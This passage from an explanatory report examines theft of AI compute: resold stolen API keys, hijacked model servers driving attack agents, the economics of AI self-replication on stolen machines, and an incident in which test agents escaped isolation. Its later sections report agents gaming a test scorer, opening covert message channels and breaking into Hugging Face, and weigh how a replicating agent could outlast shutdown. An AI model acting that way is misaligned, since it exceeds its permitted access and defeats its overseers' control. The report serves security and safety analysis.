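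Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a post published with the amended complaint, divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often offered different levels of service at different prices. Microsoft doesn't state those prices, the group's income or how customers paid, although it asked the court to make the defendants hand over their profits.

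Microsoft invalidated the stolen keys and gave the affected customers new ones, which ended the group's use of those keys by September 2024. But Microsoft warned that the group would probably start again once it had stolen more keys, and alleged that the group's members kept communicating to advance the scheme until at least January 2025.

A federal judge in Virginia then allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, and the court papers became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Most of the named people lived outside the United States, but their web addresses ended in .net and .org. The organisations that manage those addresses are both based in Reston, Virginia, so a court there could act without finding any of the defendants.

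The seizure and the publication of the court papers caused a quarrel within the group. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame others. In one email, the sender claimed that a website was selling Azure keys and that a proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email without confirming either claim.

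An anonymous post on a discussion board said that "Fiz", the alias Microsoft attributes to Yadegarnia, had revealed his first name on two code-hosting sites. Microsoft hasn't explained how it identified him, but in its complaint it links him to the de3u code and mentions no payment records. A seller who publishes software under an alias can therefore give investigators a lead that a cryptojacker using a stock mining program doesn't.

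Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere. In its timeline *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, it claims that the action cut off the group's income, but gives no figures. The timeline lists arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, but none in this one.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Pillar Security, an AI security company, found a shop that operated more openly. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes what the company learned from a honeypot, a decoy made to look like a badly protected AI server. The honeypot recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

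Cohen and Fogel traced some of this activity to silver.inc, a website that called itself a "Unified LLM API Gateway" and resold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. It used a hosting company in the Netherlands that Cohen and Fogel describe as bulletproof, meaning that the company ignores complaints about its customers.

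The operation relied on public services that scan the internet and list the machines they find. Servers linked to silver.inc typically tested a newly listed machine two to eight hours after a scan. They tried common placeholder passwords, requested a list of available models and checked the quality of the models' answers. The administrator's page displayed the alias "Hecker", but Cohen and Fogel don't give the person's real name.

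The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of silver.inc's size because they came from several groups, as the fuller version of the report by Cohen and Fogel shows. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that looked for servers connecting AI models to files and databases, and the researchers found no confirmed link between that campaign and silver.inc. The report's daily average of 972 sessions also doesn't match its stated period, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day.

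Pillar calls this the first attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace, although 11 months earlier Microsoft had named four alleged members of a group selling access. The evidence that exposed servers were tested is stronger than the evidence of what silver.inc delivered to its customers. An exposed server can usually supply only the models its owner has installed or pays for, so a shop offering models from more than 30 providers probably had other sources too, such as stolen keys. Cohen and Fogel don't report buying access to find out, and they don't estimate the shop's sales. The shop was still running when they published on 28 January 2026.

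### The METR key

A much larger theft in 2026 can't yet be counted as resale. In March, someone stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server meant to admit only people with an approved Google login. A fault in the app, which the researcher had built with AI, silently switched off the login check and left the server open to anyone for several days.

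METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. Once inside, the attacker got an agent's API key by asking the agent for it, and added a new login to be able to return. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day. An unnamed AI developer had given METR the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the amount is therefore the credits' commercial value, not money that METR lost.

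Large tests often caused heavy use and spurious error messages at METR, so neither stood out to staff. METR wasn't paying for the credits, and the key had no spending limit because the developer offered no way to set one. Once staff realised the extra use wasn't part of a test, they found the server, stopped it and replaced every credential on it.

METR doesn't disclose what the attacker did with the credits. He may have sold access to hundreds of customers or run many agents for himself, and the total spent would fit either. The developer handled every request, so it might be able to tell which he did. In May, attackers, possibly the same ones, probed METR's systems. METR had received a warning that they appeared to want money and might be looking for access to advanced models, but METR doesn't connect them to the earlier theft.

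If the attacker had sold all of the credits at silver.inc's discounts, he would have collected between $240,000 and $360,000, or 40 to 60 cents per dollar of stolen service. Parks made about 28 cents per dollar of cloud computing by mining. Resale therefore looks more profitable per dollar stolen, but a seller has to find buyers, while a mining pool accepts every valid share.

### Who can interfere with a seller

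A seller doesn't need a mining pool, but he depends on several other parties. The table compares them with the chokepoints in mining.

| What the seller needs | Who can interfere | Closest equivalent in mining |
|---|---|---|
| A working key | The AI provider or the key's owner | A pool that bans a wallet |
| An exposed server | The server's owner | The owner of a hijacked machine |
| A domain, a shopfront and a proxy | Domain registries, hosting companies, messaging services | The host of a mining proxy |
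| Payment | PayPal, or an exchange if customers pay in coins | An exchange |
| Customers | Police or researchers who pose as buyers | None, because the pool buys the work |

Revoking a key hurts a seller more than banning a wallet hurts a cryptojacker. A banned cryptojacker can move to another pool, but no other company will accept a revoked key, so the seller has to steal a replacement. But a seller with many keys may hardly notice losing one, and Microsoft expected Storm-2139 to recover in this way.

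The provider also has to find out that someone has stolen the key. Azure's systems scanned requests for forbidden content and stored them for up to 30 days by default, and Microsoft discovered Storm-2139 through the pictures the group's customers made. Content scanning would not catch a seller whose customers only write ordinary software. A spending limit works even if nobody notices the theft. At the METR attacker's average rate, a limit of $10,000 would have stopped him in about eight and a half hours. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, but someone still has to respond to them.

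Like mining pools, AI providers have mixed incentives, because they can charge the victim for stolen use. But a provider that insists on payment may lose the customer, and if the victim was using free credits, the provider bears the cost.

Taking payment exposes the seller almost as much as cashing out exposes a cryptojacker. PayPal can freeze an account and give police the holder's details, though Cohen and Fogel don't report that it acted against silver.inc. If customers pay in bitcoins or monero, the seller faces the same choice of exchanges and swap services as someone who mined the coins. The seller can also use a false identity, as Ho allegedly did with his cloud accounts. But his payments are easier to find than a cryptojacker's, because an investigator can buy access and see where the money goes.

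Such a purchase could also expose the stolen keys. An investigator could send a request containing a unique phrase and ask the provider to search its records for it. A match would reveal which account the seller was using, and repeated purchases could reveal more. Huang and colleagues used test logins in a similar way to find the pool behind a mining proxy, but none of the investigators in these cases describes sending such a request. The method depends on the provider keeping records of requests, so it wouldn't work on an exposed server running a model with published weights unless the server's owner kept records and cooperated.

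## Stolen AI models used to run attacks: two cases from 2026

A thief who uses someone else's AI model for his own work, instead of selling access to it, needs no shopfront, customers or payment account. In 2026 the security companies Sysdig and Symantec each recorded an attempt at this, with a model choosing the steps of a computer attack. The person Sysdig observed in June had nothing to cash out. The operators of the agent that Symantec described in October also planned to install Monero miners, so they would still have had coins to sell.

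### Model servers open to anyone

Ollama is a free program for running models with published weights on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't ask for a password.

Security companies usually put the number of exposed Ollama servers at 175,000. The figure comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research team of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys, which scans the internet. The study found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Just over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

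That number is a running total, and far fewer servers were open at any one time.

| Servers found | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Seen at least once | 175,108 | 100% |
| Seen exactly once | about 63,000 | 36% |
| Seen more than 100 times | about 23,000 | 13% |
| Highly capable and reachable 87% of the time on average | about 5,000 | 3% |

The total may also count some machines more than once, because more than half of the servers were on telecoms companies' networks, where home customers' addresses can change. A thief with a long job to run would mostly want the 5,000 in the last row.

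Most of these servers run small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion weights. 72% of the models use a compressed format that stores each weight in half a byte. In that format, a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Such models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, so an attacker who relies on them should expect many wrong answers.

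Nearly half of the servers offer tool calling, which lets a model reply with a request to use a piece of software. SentinelLABS describes these servers as able to execute functions, but often the model only requests the tool, and the program that sent the prompt runs it. An attacker can therefore keep his hacking software on his own machine and use someone else's model only to make the decisions.

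### Sysdig's case: a hacking tool in development

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who used an exposed Ollama server to run attacks on practice targets. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which attributes four sessions to the same person or group because they used the same tool against the same targets and came from Indian residential connections. The first session began on 12 June 2026 from a home or small-business internet connection in Hyderabad and lasted about eight and a half hours. The other three, on 14 June, lasted about six and a half hours in total. Clark says Sysdig could see what reached the server but doesn't say whether it was a decoy or belonged to a customer.

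The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could see how it was designed as well as what it did. The tool split an attack into stages, such as identifying the software on a target, matching it to known faults, writing a test for one of them and finding passwords in copied files. At each stage the model had to answer in a fixed format that the tool could read. The password stage ran well over 100 times, more than any other. A controlling stage directed the attack until the tool could run commands on the target.

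In one version, the model could only suggest attacks, and an ordinary program checked whether each one had worked. This makes a weak model more useful, because the tool can follow a wrong suggestion with another request, and the exposed server neither charged for requests nor limited them. The developer kept adding and rewriting stages during the first day, and the tool had all of them from the start of its next run.

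The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server can't run because their weights aren't public. Clark infers that the tool could work with any supplier and that its operator had redirected it from paid services to the free server. The other four had published weights. Three of these were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and the fourth was a 70-billion-weight model that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests.

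The operator may not have saved much money. Two of the three commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were among their makers' cheaper ones, and a few hundred short requests to them would probably have cost a few dollars at most. Anonymity may have mattered more, since the server required no account and no AI company was checking the requests. Someone who ran the tool against thousands of targets would save more.

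There was no cash-out step. Clark writes that the developer was not reselling access, and the sessions produced only test results and a better hacking tool, which the developer could use directly. No pool, exchange or payment company had a transaction it could refuse. The server's owner could have ended the theft by closing the port or requiring a password, but Clark points out that owners who leave a server exposed are usually not watching it.

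It remains unclear what the tool was for, because a student avoiding a bill and a criminal preparing for real attacks could have left the same traces. Every target was on a private network that outsiders can't reach. Some were invented applications that the developer had set up for practice, and on 14 June the tool also targeted addresses in a range used by Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking legally. The tool's instructions described the work as an authorised test. Clark treats this as a way to keep the model cooperative, but for practice machines it may also have been true. He accepts that the tool could have legitimate uses, although taking the computing power was illegal either way.

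Sysdig sells security software, and Clark's article advertises it, so the company gains if readers find the threat alarming. Clark writes that the cost of running such tools is "collapsing toward zero", a large claim to base on one person's practice sessions. But he also reports the facts that weaken his case, and he published the network addresses and text markers that other companies need to search their own records for the tool.

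Other incidents involved more realistic targets. On 19 March 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team at another security company, recorded someone sending the toolset of HexStrike AI, an open-source collection of more than 150 hacking tools, to an exposed Ollama server. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), Zenity also saw an operator use an exposed server to direct an attack framework at a working French auction site. Infobae doesn't report whether the attack succeeded.

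The evidence of successful attacks is better in cases where the source of the model is unknown. In May, Sysdig documented an agent that reached a victim's internal database, but Sysdig couldn't see where the model ran. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's researchers later found an attacker's server that held data stolen from victims and a system of several AI agents. The agents compared web applications before and after security updates, worked out which fault each update had fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on it without human involvement. The operator had API keys for the models, but Help Net Security doesn't report whether they were stolen. None of these cases has both a confirmed victim and a model that was certainly stolen.

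### Symantec's case: an agent with a "Skynet" mode

Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar discovered the second tool using a decoy AI server like Pillar's. The tool's operators sent the decoy their complete instructions in the summer of 2026, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out. Symantec published its findings on 21 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the request described about 74 tools to the model. Some tools searched the internet for targets, while others attacked common web software, copied databases, collected passwords or controlled a botnet. The operators called one agent mode "Skynet", after the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. In this mode, the model was meant to find targets, infect them and install miners for up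 to 100,000 steps without human approval. At one step every ten seconds, that would take more than 11 days.

Stolen inference would save far more money here than in Sysdig's case. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each step used 10,000 tokens, 100,000 steps would use a billion tokens and cost $3,000 at $3 per million. The operators also used other people's servers and keys, so an AI company couldn't stop them simply by banning an account they owned.

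The operators set a limit of 100,000 steps, but nobody has reported how many the agent took. The 74 tool descriptions show what the model could request, but they don't establish that the tools worked, because the code stays with the operator and the decoy ran none of it. The instructions were also meant to make commercial models ignore their safety rules, but a decoy can't show whether any of those models would have obeyed.

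TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec doesn't say how many victims or attackers there were. Even so, the article describes the criminals as having stolen data, which the decoy's records can't confirm.

The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed settings files. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its own Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. The two totals can't be compared directly, since one session can contain many requests, and some of the same scanners may have visited both companies' decoys. Both totals are good evidence that strangers will find an open model server, but they don't measure how many use one to run attacks.

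Symantec also sells security products, and outsiders can't easily check its main evidence, which comes from a decoy it controls. The press accounts mostly repeat its findings. Symantec's description of the instructions is more reliable than any estimate of the danger, because the decoy captured the instructions themselves.

Both investigations were possible because a model must receive its instructions in readable form, so whoever controls the server can read the thief's plans. A mining pool learns much less from a cryptojacker. A thief can test a server's answers before trusting it, as the servers linked to silver.inc did, but a decoy backed by a real model could pass that test.

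### Why Symantec's operators still needed to sell coins

According to Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali*, the owner of the exposed model would have paid for the inference used by Symantec's agent, while the owners of other servers would have had their passwords stolen and miners installed on their machines.

A day after the agent's instructions arrived, the decoy received a second request from a different address, containing a disguised script that would download XMRig and hide it. The script seemed to target servers that handle video from security cameras. Someone else may have sent the second request, but the agent's own instructions also included installing miners, so there is evidence of the operators' interest in mining either way.

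Each camera server would earn very little. At the April 2026 rate of about $33 a day for a million hashes a second, a small machine computing 500 hashes a second would make less than two cents a day, and 10,000 of them would make about $165. Sums this small can still be worthwhile if a stolen model finds and infects the machines.

The agent also had tools to look for more leaked keys and open model servers. Symantec took these as signs of a design "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". Each new key or server supplies more inference directly, so no money has to change hands. If this part of the design worked, the operators could keep the agent's model running without using a mining pool or an exchange.

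The attackers could not spend inference as money, however. To spend what the miners earned, they would still need a mining pool and then a buyer for the coins. The miner's settings could also lead an investigator to their wallet, whereas the developer in Sysdig's case left no payment details.

Some thieves make their mining harder to interrupt. Akamai analysed malware that installs XMRig along with a peer-to-peer networking program, which lets machines connect to one another instead of relying on a central server. Defenders may then have no single proxy to target with Akamai's XMRogue tool, which was designed to get such proxies banned.

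Dropping the miners wouldn't necessarily have spared the attackers Symantec described from having to cash out, because they would still have needed buyers for the stolen databases and passwords, or a way to collect money from the victims. Stolen inference made their attacks cheaper but didn't bring in money.

Spies, by contrast, want the information itself. Google's researchers found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage, although Help Net Security doesn't report that the group used stolen models. A spy group that did use them could use both the stolen inference and the stolen files directly, without needing to sell either.

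## An AI agent that runs itself on stolen machines

The developer Sysdig observed depended on one exposed server. An AI agent would be harder to stop if it copied its own model onto a hijacked machine, ran there, and used that machine to take over the next one. Researchers call this autonomous replication when the agent does it without human help. An agent has no living expenses, so it might never need to turn stolen computing power into money.

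The argument that such an agent needs no cash-out has four premises:

1. The agent's main running cost is inference.
2. A hijacked machine can supply that inference directly.
3. The agent can move to new machines, and replace the ones it loses, without paying anyone.
4. The agent needs nothing else that costs money.

If all four are true, the agent can keep running without a mining pool, an exchange or a bank.

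### Paying for computers or taking them

In some of the best-known accounts of autonomous replication, the agent pays for its own computing power. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes an agent that opens a cloud account, pays for a virtual machine, installs its weights there and starts a second copy. The post treats the agent's ability to pay for GPUs as one of the main unknowns. At an illustrative price of $1 an hour for a GPU, the agent has to earn $1 an hour, continuously and by itself. An agent that earns more can save up for another copy, which also earns, so the number of copies grows exponentially. The author expects this growth to level off eventually, but thinks the agent might by then be as hard to remove as an endemic virus.

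METR, whose API key was stolen in 2026, described a similar route in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In its main scenario, AI agents outside anyone's control make money, for example through fraud, and then use it to obtain computing power.

An agent on this route has to receive money from victims or customers through an account or a wallet, then pay a company that rents or sells GPUs. Either step can involve identity checks. People who worry about this route reply that some firms rent out GPUs with hardly any checks, and that an agent could hire people to buy hardware for it. The payments are a weak point only if enough sellers check buyers' identities.

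An agent that steals its computers faces a different test. Suppose each copy takes over r suitable machines a day and keeps each machine for L days on average. The number of copies grows if

r × L > 1

If owners typically clean a machine after ten days, each copy of the agent has to capture more than one new machine in that time for the agent to spread. Higher GPU prices wouldn't make this harder, though they would raise costs for an agent that rents its machines. But the stealing agent's growth is limited by the number of machines that are both poorly protected and powerful enough to run its model, whereas an agent with money can rent any machine on the market.

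Commenters on the LessWrong post raised a related difficulty, that an agent in the wild would constantly have to fight off people trying to detect it and shut it down. One accepted that defences would slow such agents down a lot, but worried that somebody might release one whose only goal was to make as many copies of itself as possible. Such an agent would need money only to pay for computers, so it would lose little by stealing them instead.

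### What a stolen GPU is worth

Inference is the largest cost for an agent that works around the clock. At $2 an hour, one GPU costs $17,520 a year, while a web domain typically costs less than $20. The exception is an agent trying to train a better version of itself, because training could need far more computing power than running the current version.

An hour on one hijacked data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory illustrates why an agent would prefer inference to mining. A suitable model is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which researchers copied between machines in some of the tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). It has 122 billion weights, of which about 10 billion are active for each token. At half a byte per weight, it fits on the GPU in 61 gigabytes, leaving some room for working memory.

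The other inputs are round assumptions:

- The GPU rents for $2 an hour.
- Mining earns it $1 a day, because few valuable coins suited to GPUs remain since Ether dropped proof of work.
- The model produces 1,000 tokens a second when it serves many requests at once, or 100 a second for a single agent.
- A company that sells access to the same model charges $1 per million tokens.

An hour of mining earns about 4 cents. Serving many requests for an hour produces 3.6 million tokens, which would cost $3.60 to buy. That price is higher than the GPU's rent because sellers also have to cover the hours when their GPUs are idle. A single agent gets only 360,000 tokens in an hour, worth 36 cents, because most of the GPU's capacity goes unused while the agent waits for its own commands to finish.

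Even in that wasteful case, the tokens are worth almost nine times as much as the coins, so they would still be worth more if mining income were five times higher than assumed. The thief saves only a modest amount, though, because an agent that needs 360,000 tokens an hour could buy them for less than $9 a day. The larger benefit is that no AI company can cut the agent off.

To collect the $2 rental price, the agent would have to find customers for the GPU and take their money, as sellers of stolen model access do.

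### What an ordinary server is worth

Most machines that cryptojackers take over have no such GPU. Suppose a server that rents for $1.20 an hour, with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, mines Monero at 10,000 hashes a second. At WhatToMine's April 2026 rate of about $33 a day for a million hashes a second, it would earn about 33 cents a day, or 1.4 cents an hour.

Inference on this server is slow because the processor has to read every active weight from memory for each token. If it can read 50 gigabytes a second, and a model with 14 billion weights takes up 7 gigabytes, the server can produce at most 7 tokens a second, or about 25,000 an hour. If access to a model that small costs 10 cents per million tokens, the hour's output is worth about a quarter of a cent.

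Larger models are less practical on this server. One with 70 billion weights, all active at once, takes up 35 gigabytes and would run at 1.4 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take almost 12 minutes. The 122-billion-weight model needs 61 of the server's 64 gigabytes, which leaves only 3 for the operating system and other software. With twice the memory, the server could run it at up to 10 tokens a second, because only a twelfth of the weights are active at a time. Models built this way make ordinary servers more useful to a thief than they used to be, but a GPU is still far faster.

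| One hour of stolen use | Data-centre GPU | Server without a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rental price | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Coins mined | about 4 cents | about 1.4 cents |
| Tokens produced | 3.6 million from the large model (360,000 for a single agent) | up to 25,000 from a small model |
| Cost of buying those tokens | $3.60 (36 cents for a single agent) | about a quarter of a cent |

Inference is therefore the better use of the GPU, where it is worth 9 to 86 times as much as mining, but on the ordinary server mining is worth about five times as much as inference. In addition, 1.4 cents would buy nearly 14,000 tokens from the large model, which an agent would probably prefer to 25,000 from the small one.

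An agent that held only ordinary servers and wanted a GPU would do better to mine cryptocurrency on them and rent one. Renting one GPU would take about 145 such servers mining all the time. The botnet behind Akamai's first XMRogue test, at 3.3 million hashes a second, would have earned enough to rent a little over two GPUs, before fees. The agent would then need a mining pool and somebody to take its coins, though under the no-cash-out argument it should need neither.

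*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) says cryptojackers on cloud infrastructure mine Monero because most of it lacks GPUs, even though GPU mining was more lucrative at the time. An agent that needs a capable model can therefore skip the cash-out only on the minority of machines that can run one. The operators Symantec described had split the work in the same way, using stolen model access for reasoning and running miners on the camera servers.

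### The $53 estimate, and renting computers back

Lang's article is also the source of a widely repeated estimate that a victim of cryptojacking pays $53 for every dollar the thief makes. The estimate concerns TeamTNT, a cryptojacking group active since 2019 that may have been one person. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) gives totals of more than $8,100 in coins for the thief and more than $430,000 in costs for the victims.

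Sysdig estimated the victims' costs from the coins the group received, not from the victims' bills. Its researchers found ten of the group's Monero wallets, which had received about 40 coins worth around $200 each at April 2022 prices. They then mined on rented Amazon machines in many configurations and found a median cost of about $11,000 per coin. At that rate, 40 coins would cost $440,000 to mine, close to the published figure. The ratio of 53 is therefore the cost of mining one coin on Amazon divided by the coin's value.

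Lang warns that the group probably had other wallets and that the true damage was much higher. Extra coins would raise the totals but not change the ratio, because they would add to both the group's earnings and the victims' losses. The ratio does depend on what victims pay for computing. Those who own their servers pay only for the extra electricity, and some of TeamTNT's victims may not have been paying Amazon's prices. The ratio also depends on the price of Monero and the difficulty of mining it, both of which change constantly.

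The ordinary server in the table gives a rough check on Sysdig's estimate with newer figures. It costs $1.20 an hour and earns 1.4 cents, so its owner pays about $87 for each dollar mined. If it computed 16,000 hashes a second instead of 10,000, the owner would pay about $55. Sysdig's estimate therefore still looks right for Monero on rented servers, to within about a factor of two. Losses were much lower for Parks and Armbrust, who both mined Ether. Parks's victims lost about $3.60 for each dollar he mined in 2021, and Armbrust's former employer lost a little over $6.

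If the estimate holds, a thief who mines on a stolen server and rents an identical one with the proceeds gets back about 2% of the computing power he took, or 68 seconds for each hour. Exchange fees would reduce that. If he rented from a company that charged half of Amazon's price, he would get back about 4% before fees.

Because mining recovers only 2% of what a stolen machine's time costs, a thief who can use the machine directly has a strong reason to do so. The low return matters less to a thief who can't. An agent can do almost nothing with an hour on a server that is too small for its model, so it gains by mining there and spending the proceeds on GPU time.

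### Models that don't fit on one machine

The 122-billion-weight model fits on a single GPU, but an agent may need a larger model to break into well-protected machines. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so it needs at least seven 80-gigabyte GPUs. Data-centre servers often hold eight GPUs with fast links between them, so one server would be enough, and it would work much better than a botnet of scattered machines.

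An agent could split the model across scattered machines by its layers, the processing stages that each token passes through in order. Each machine would hold a few layers and send its results to the next. They would send little data, perhaps tens of kilobytes per token, but the delays add up. With 20 machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds between each machine and the next, one token would take a second, and a 1,000-token answer would take about 17 minutes. If the machines were in one data centre, with delays of half a millisecond, the links would add only a hundredth of a second per token.

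Many requests can pass through the chain at once, so a large group of slow agents could still produce a lot of text. But the whole chain stops if one machine disappears. If each of the 20 machines has a 5% chance of being cleaned on a given day, the chain has a 36% chance of surviving that day. The agent could keep spare copies of each layer on other machines, but it would then need more machines.

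A larger model is better at breaking into new machines, but fewer machines can run it. Whether r × L can exceed 1 depends on whether a model of some size can break in well enough and run on enough machines. Nobody has published measurements of r or L for a working agent, so the answer is unknown. Better open-weight models raise r at every size, and defenders who use the same models to find and fix faults lower it.

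### Inference can't be saved

The third premise also requires the agent to replace lost machines. Copying the 61 gigabytes of weights to a new machine takes only about eight minutes at one gigabit per second, or about 80 minutes at 100 megabits per second, so running out of machines is the greater danger.

A cryptojacker who loses every machine keeps the coins he has already mined. If they are worth $1,000, he can rent a GPU at $2 an hour for 500 hours, or about three weeks, while he looks for new victims. Stolen computing time can't be saved for later, so an agent that runs entirely on stolen machines has no reserve and stops when it loses the last one.

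An agent can reduce the risk of losing all its stolen machines at once by running on several. If it has five, and each has a 20% chance of being lost on a given day, the chance of losing all five that day is about 1 in 3,000. This assumes the losses are independent, which they often wouldn't be. An agent that used the same fault to enter all five machines could lose them together when the owners installed the same security update.

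An agent can also store the results of inference, such as a stolen password, a working attack or a hidden way back into a server, and use them weeks later. The LessWrong author suggests that an agent could hibernate on local computers and come back after a shutdown. A dormant copy needs only disk space, but some program or person has to start it again on a machine that can run it. Stored passwords and attacks also lose value as owners change passwords and fix faults, while coins keep their value as long as the market price holds.

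Saving money therefore makes an agent that pays for computing power more resilient than one that only steals it, but it also brings back the chokepoints. An agent with $1,000 of monero still has to find a company that will accept monero as payment for renting a GPU.

### Things that stolen computers can't supply

An agent that works over the internet may need a web domain, a phone number for registering accounts, or a server at a fixed address through which its copies can find one another. Some tasks, such as signing for a delivery, need a person. These costs are tiny next to the cost of inference, but even a small payment can be a chokepoint, since an agent with no way to pay a registrar $15 can't buy a domain.

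Most of these things have free or stolen substitutes. An agent could use a hijacked website instead of a domain, a victim's email account instead of its own, and a public file-sharing service instead of a fixed server. Each substitute has an owner who can take it back, so the agent has to keep replacing the substitutes as well as its machines. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for an agent that only keeps itself running than for one with larger plans, since building anything physical would require money or somebody willing to provide the materials.

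The premise also assumes that the agent works for itself. Another commenter on the LessWrong post expected people to run replicating agents before agents could run themselves. A criminal who released an agent for income would still need to cash out.

### Whether such agents exist

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, published results for five leading models on separate abilities that an agent would need, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights and keeping a copy running. The institute judged that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they managed many of the steps. They struggled to pass identity checks, which would matter mostly to an agent that rents its computers, and to set up copies that kept running reliably, which would matter to any agent.

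A month earlier, another group had reported complete self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Their agents copied themselves to a second device and ran there without help, but they already had access to that device, which was in a test environment on the researchers' own server. The experiment did not test whether the agents could take over somebody else's machine.

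*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* covers that step. In its tests, models broke into a deliberately vulnerable machine and left a working copy of a model running on it, without human help after the first instruction. The open-weight models copied their own weights, while Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models copied the Qwen model. The 2025 researchers would not have counted copying Qwen as self-replication, because they required the copy to have the same abilities as the original. The copy would still be useful to a thief, and an agent that runs on a company's servers can leave behind an open-weight successor that the company can't switch off.

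These results support the third premise only in part. They show that models can copy themselves onto another machine, but not how often they would succeed against real owners or how long a copy would last. The test machines had planted faults that made them easier to enter than well-kept ones, and nobody was trying to remove the copy.

In publicly documented cases up to October 2026, no agent appears to have kept its own model running on stolen machines without a person behind it. The agent that Symantec described came close in design, but people had set it up and nobody knows whether it worked. ROME mined on GPUs that its developers owned.

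### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest known break-in by AI agents that nobody had told to attack the victim had nothing to do with money. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software fault and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, and had relaxed some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

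Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a service that OpenAI used to supply software packages, and then a way to reach the internet through it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

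The two accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked more than to steal answers. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended fault. They sought records of other test runs on Hugging Face that might show how to fool it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

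Before these reports appeared, the security company Cyderes wrote that the agents had no economic motive and no ransom to demand, which the later evidence supports. It also wrote that the goal was small and that the job was finished once the models had the answers. The later reports contradict this, since many agents carried on for days after getting their flags. A mining pool or an exchange could have done nothing about the attack, because the agents neither earned nor spent money.

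The agents used other people's computers to reach data and passwords, but OpenAI supplied their inference, so they were not running themselves on stolen computing power. They took control of a sandbox that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and launched later attacks from it. They also ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues report that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified. A lack of useful results also contributed to the fall.

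The case does bear on the fourth premise. Hundreds of agents found one another, divided up the work and shared stolen passwords over several days, using other people's services instead of buying a domain or renting a server. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service, it wiped an earlier message board without realising its significance, and the agents had a new one running within days.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether the agents could have kept running without OpenAI's computers. On 19 July OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity and the company began stopping the test runs, which it could do because the models were running as part of its own evaluation. If the agents had first installed an open-weight model on Hugging Face's machines and handed the work over to it, stopping the test runs would not have been enough to end that work.

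## Which defences disappear and which remain

If an agent ran on hijacked machines and never mined or sold anything, mining pools and exchanges couldn't interfere with it, but other defences might still work.

In the table below, "working" means the defence can stop or expose a thief in the usual case. "Weakened" means thieves have a practical way round it, or it covers only some of them. "Absent" means the thief never reaches the step where the defence applies. The two columns for direct use assume that nobody sells the output. The last column is inference, since nobody has documented an agent running itself on stolen machines.

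| Defence | Mining | Resale of model access | Direct use by a person | Agent running itself | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
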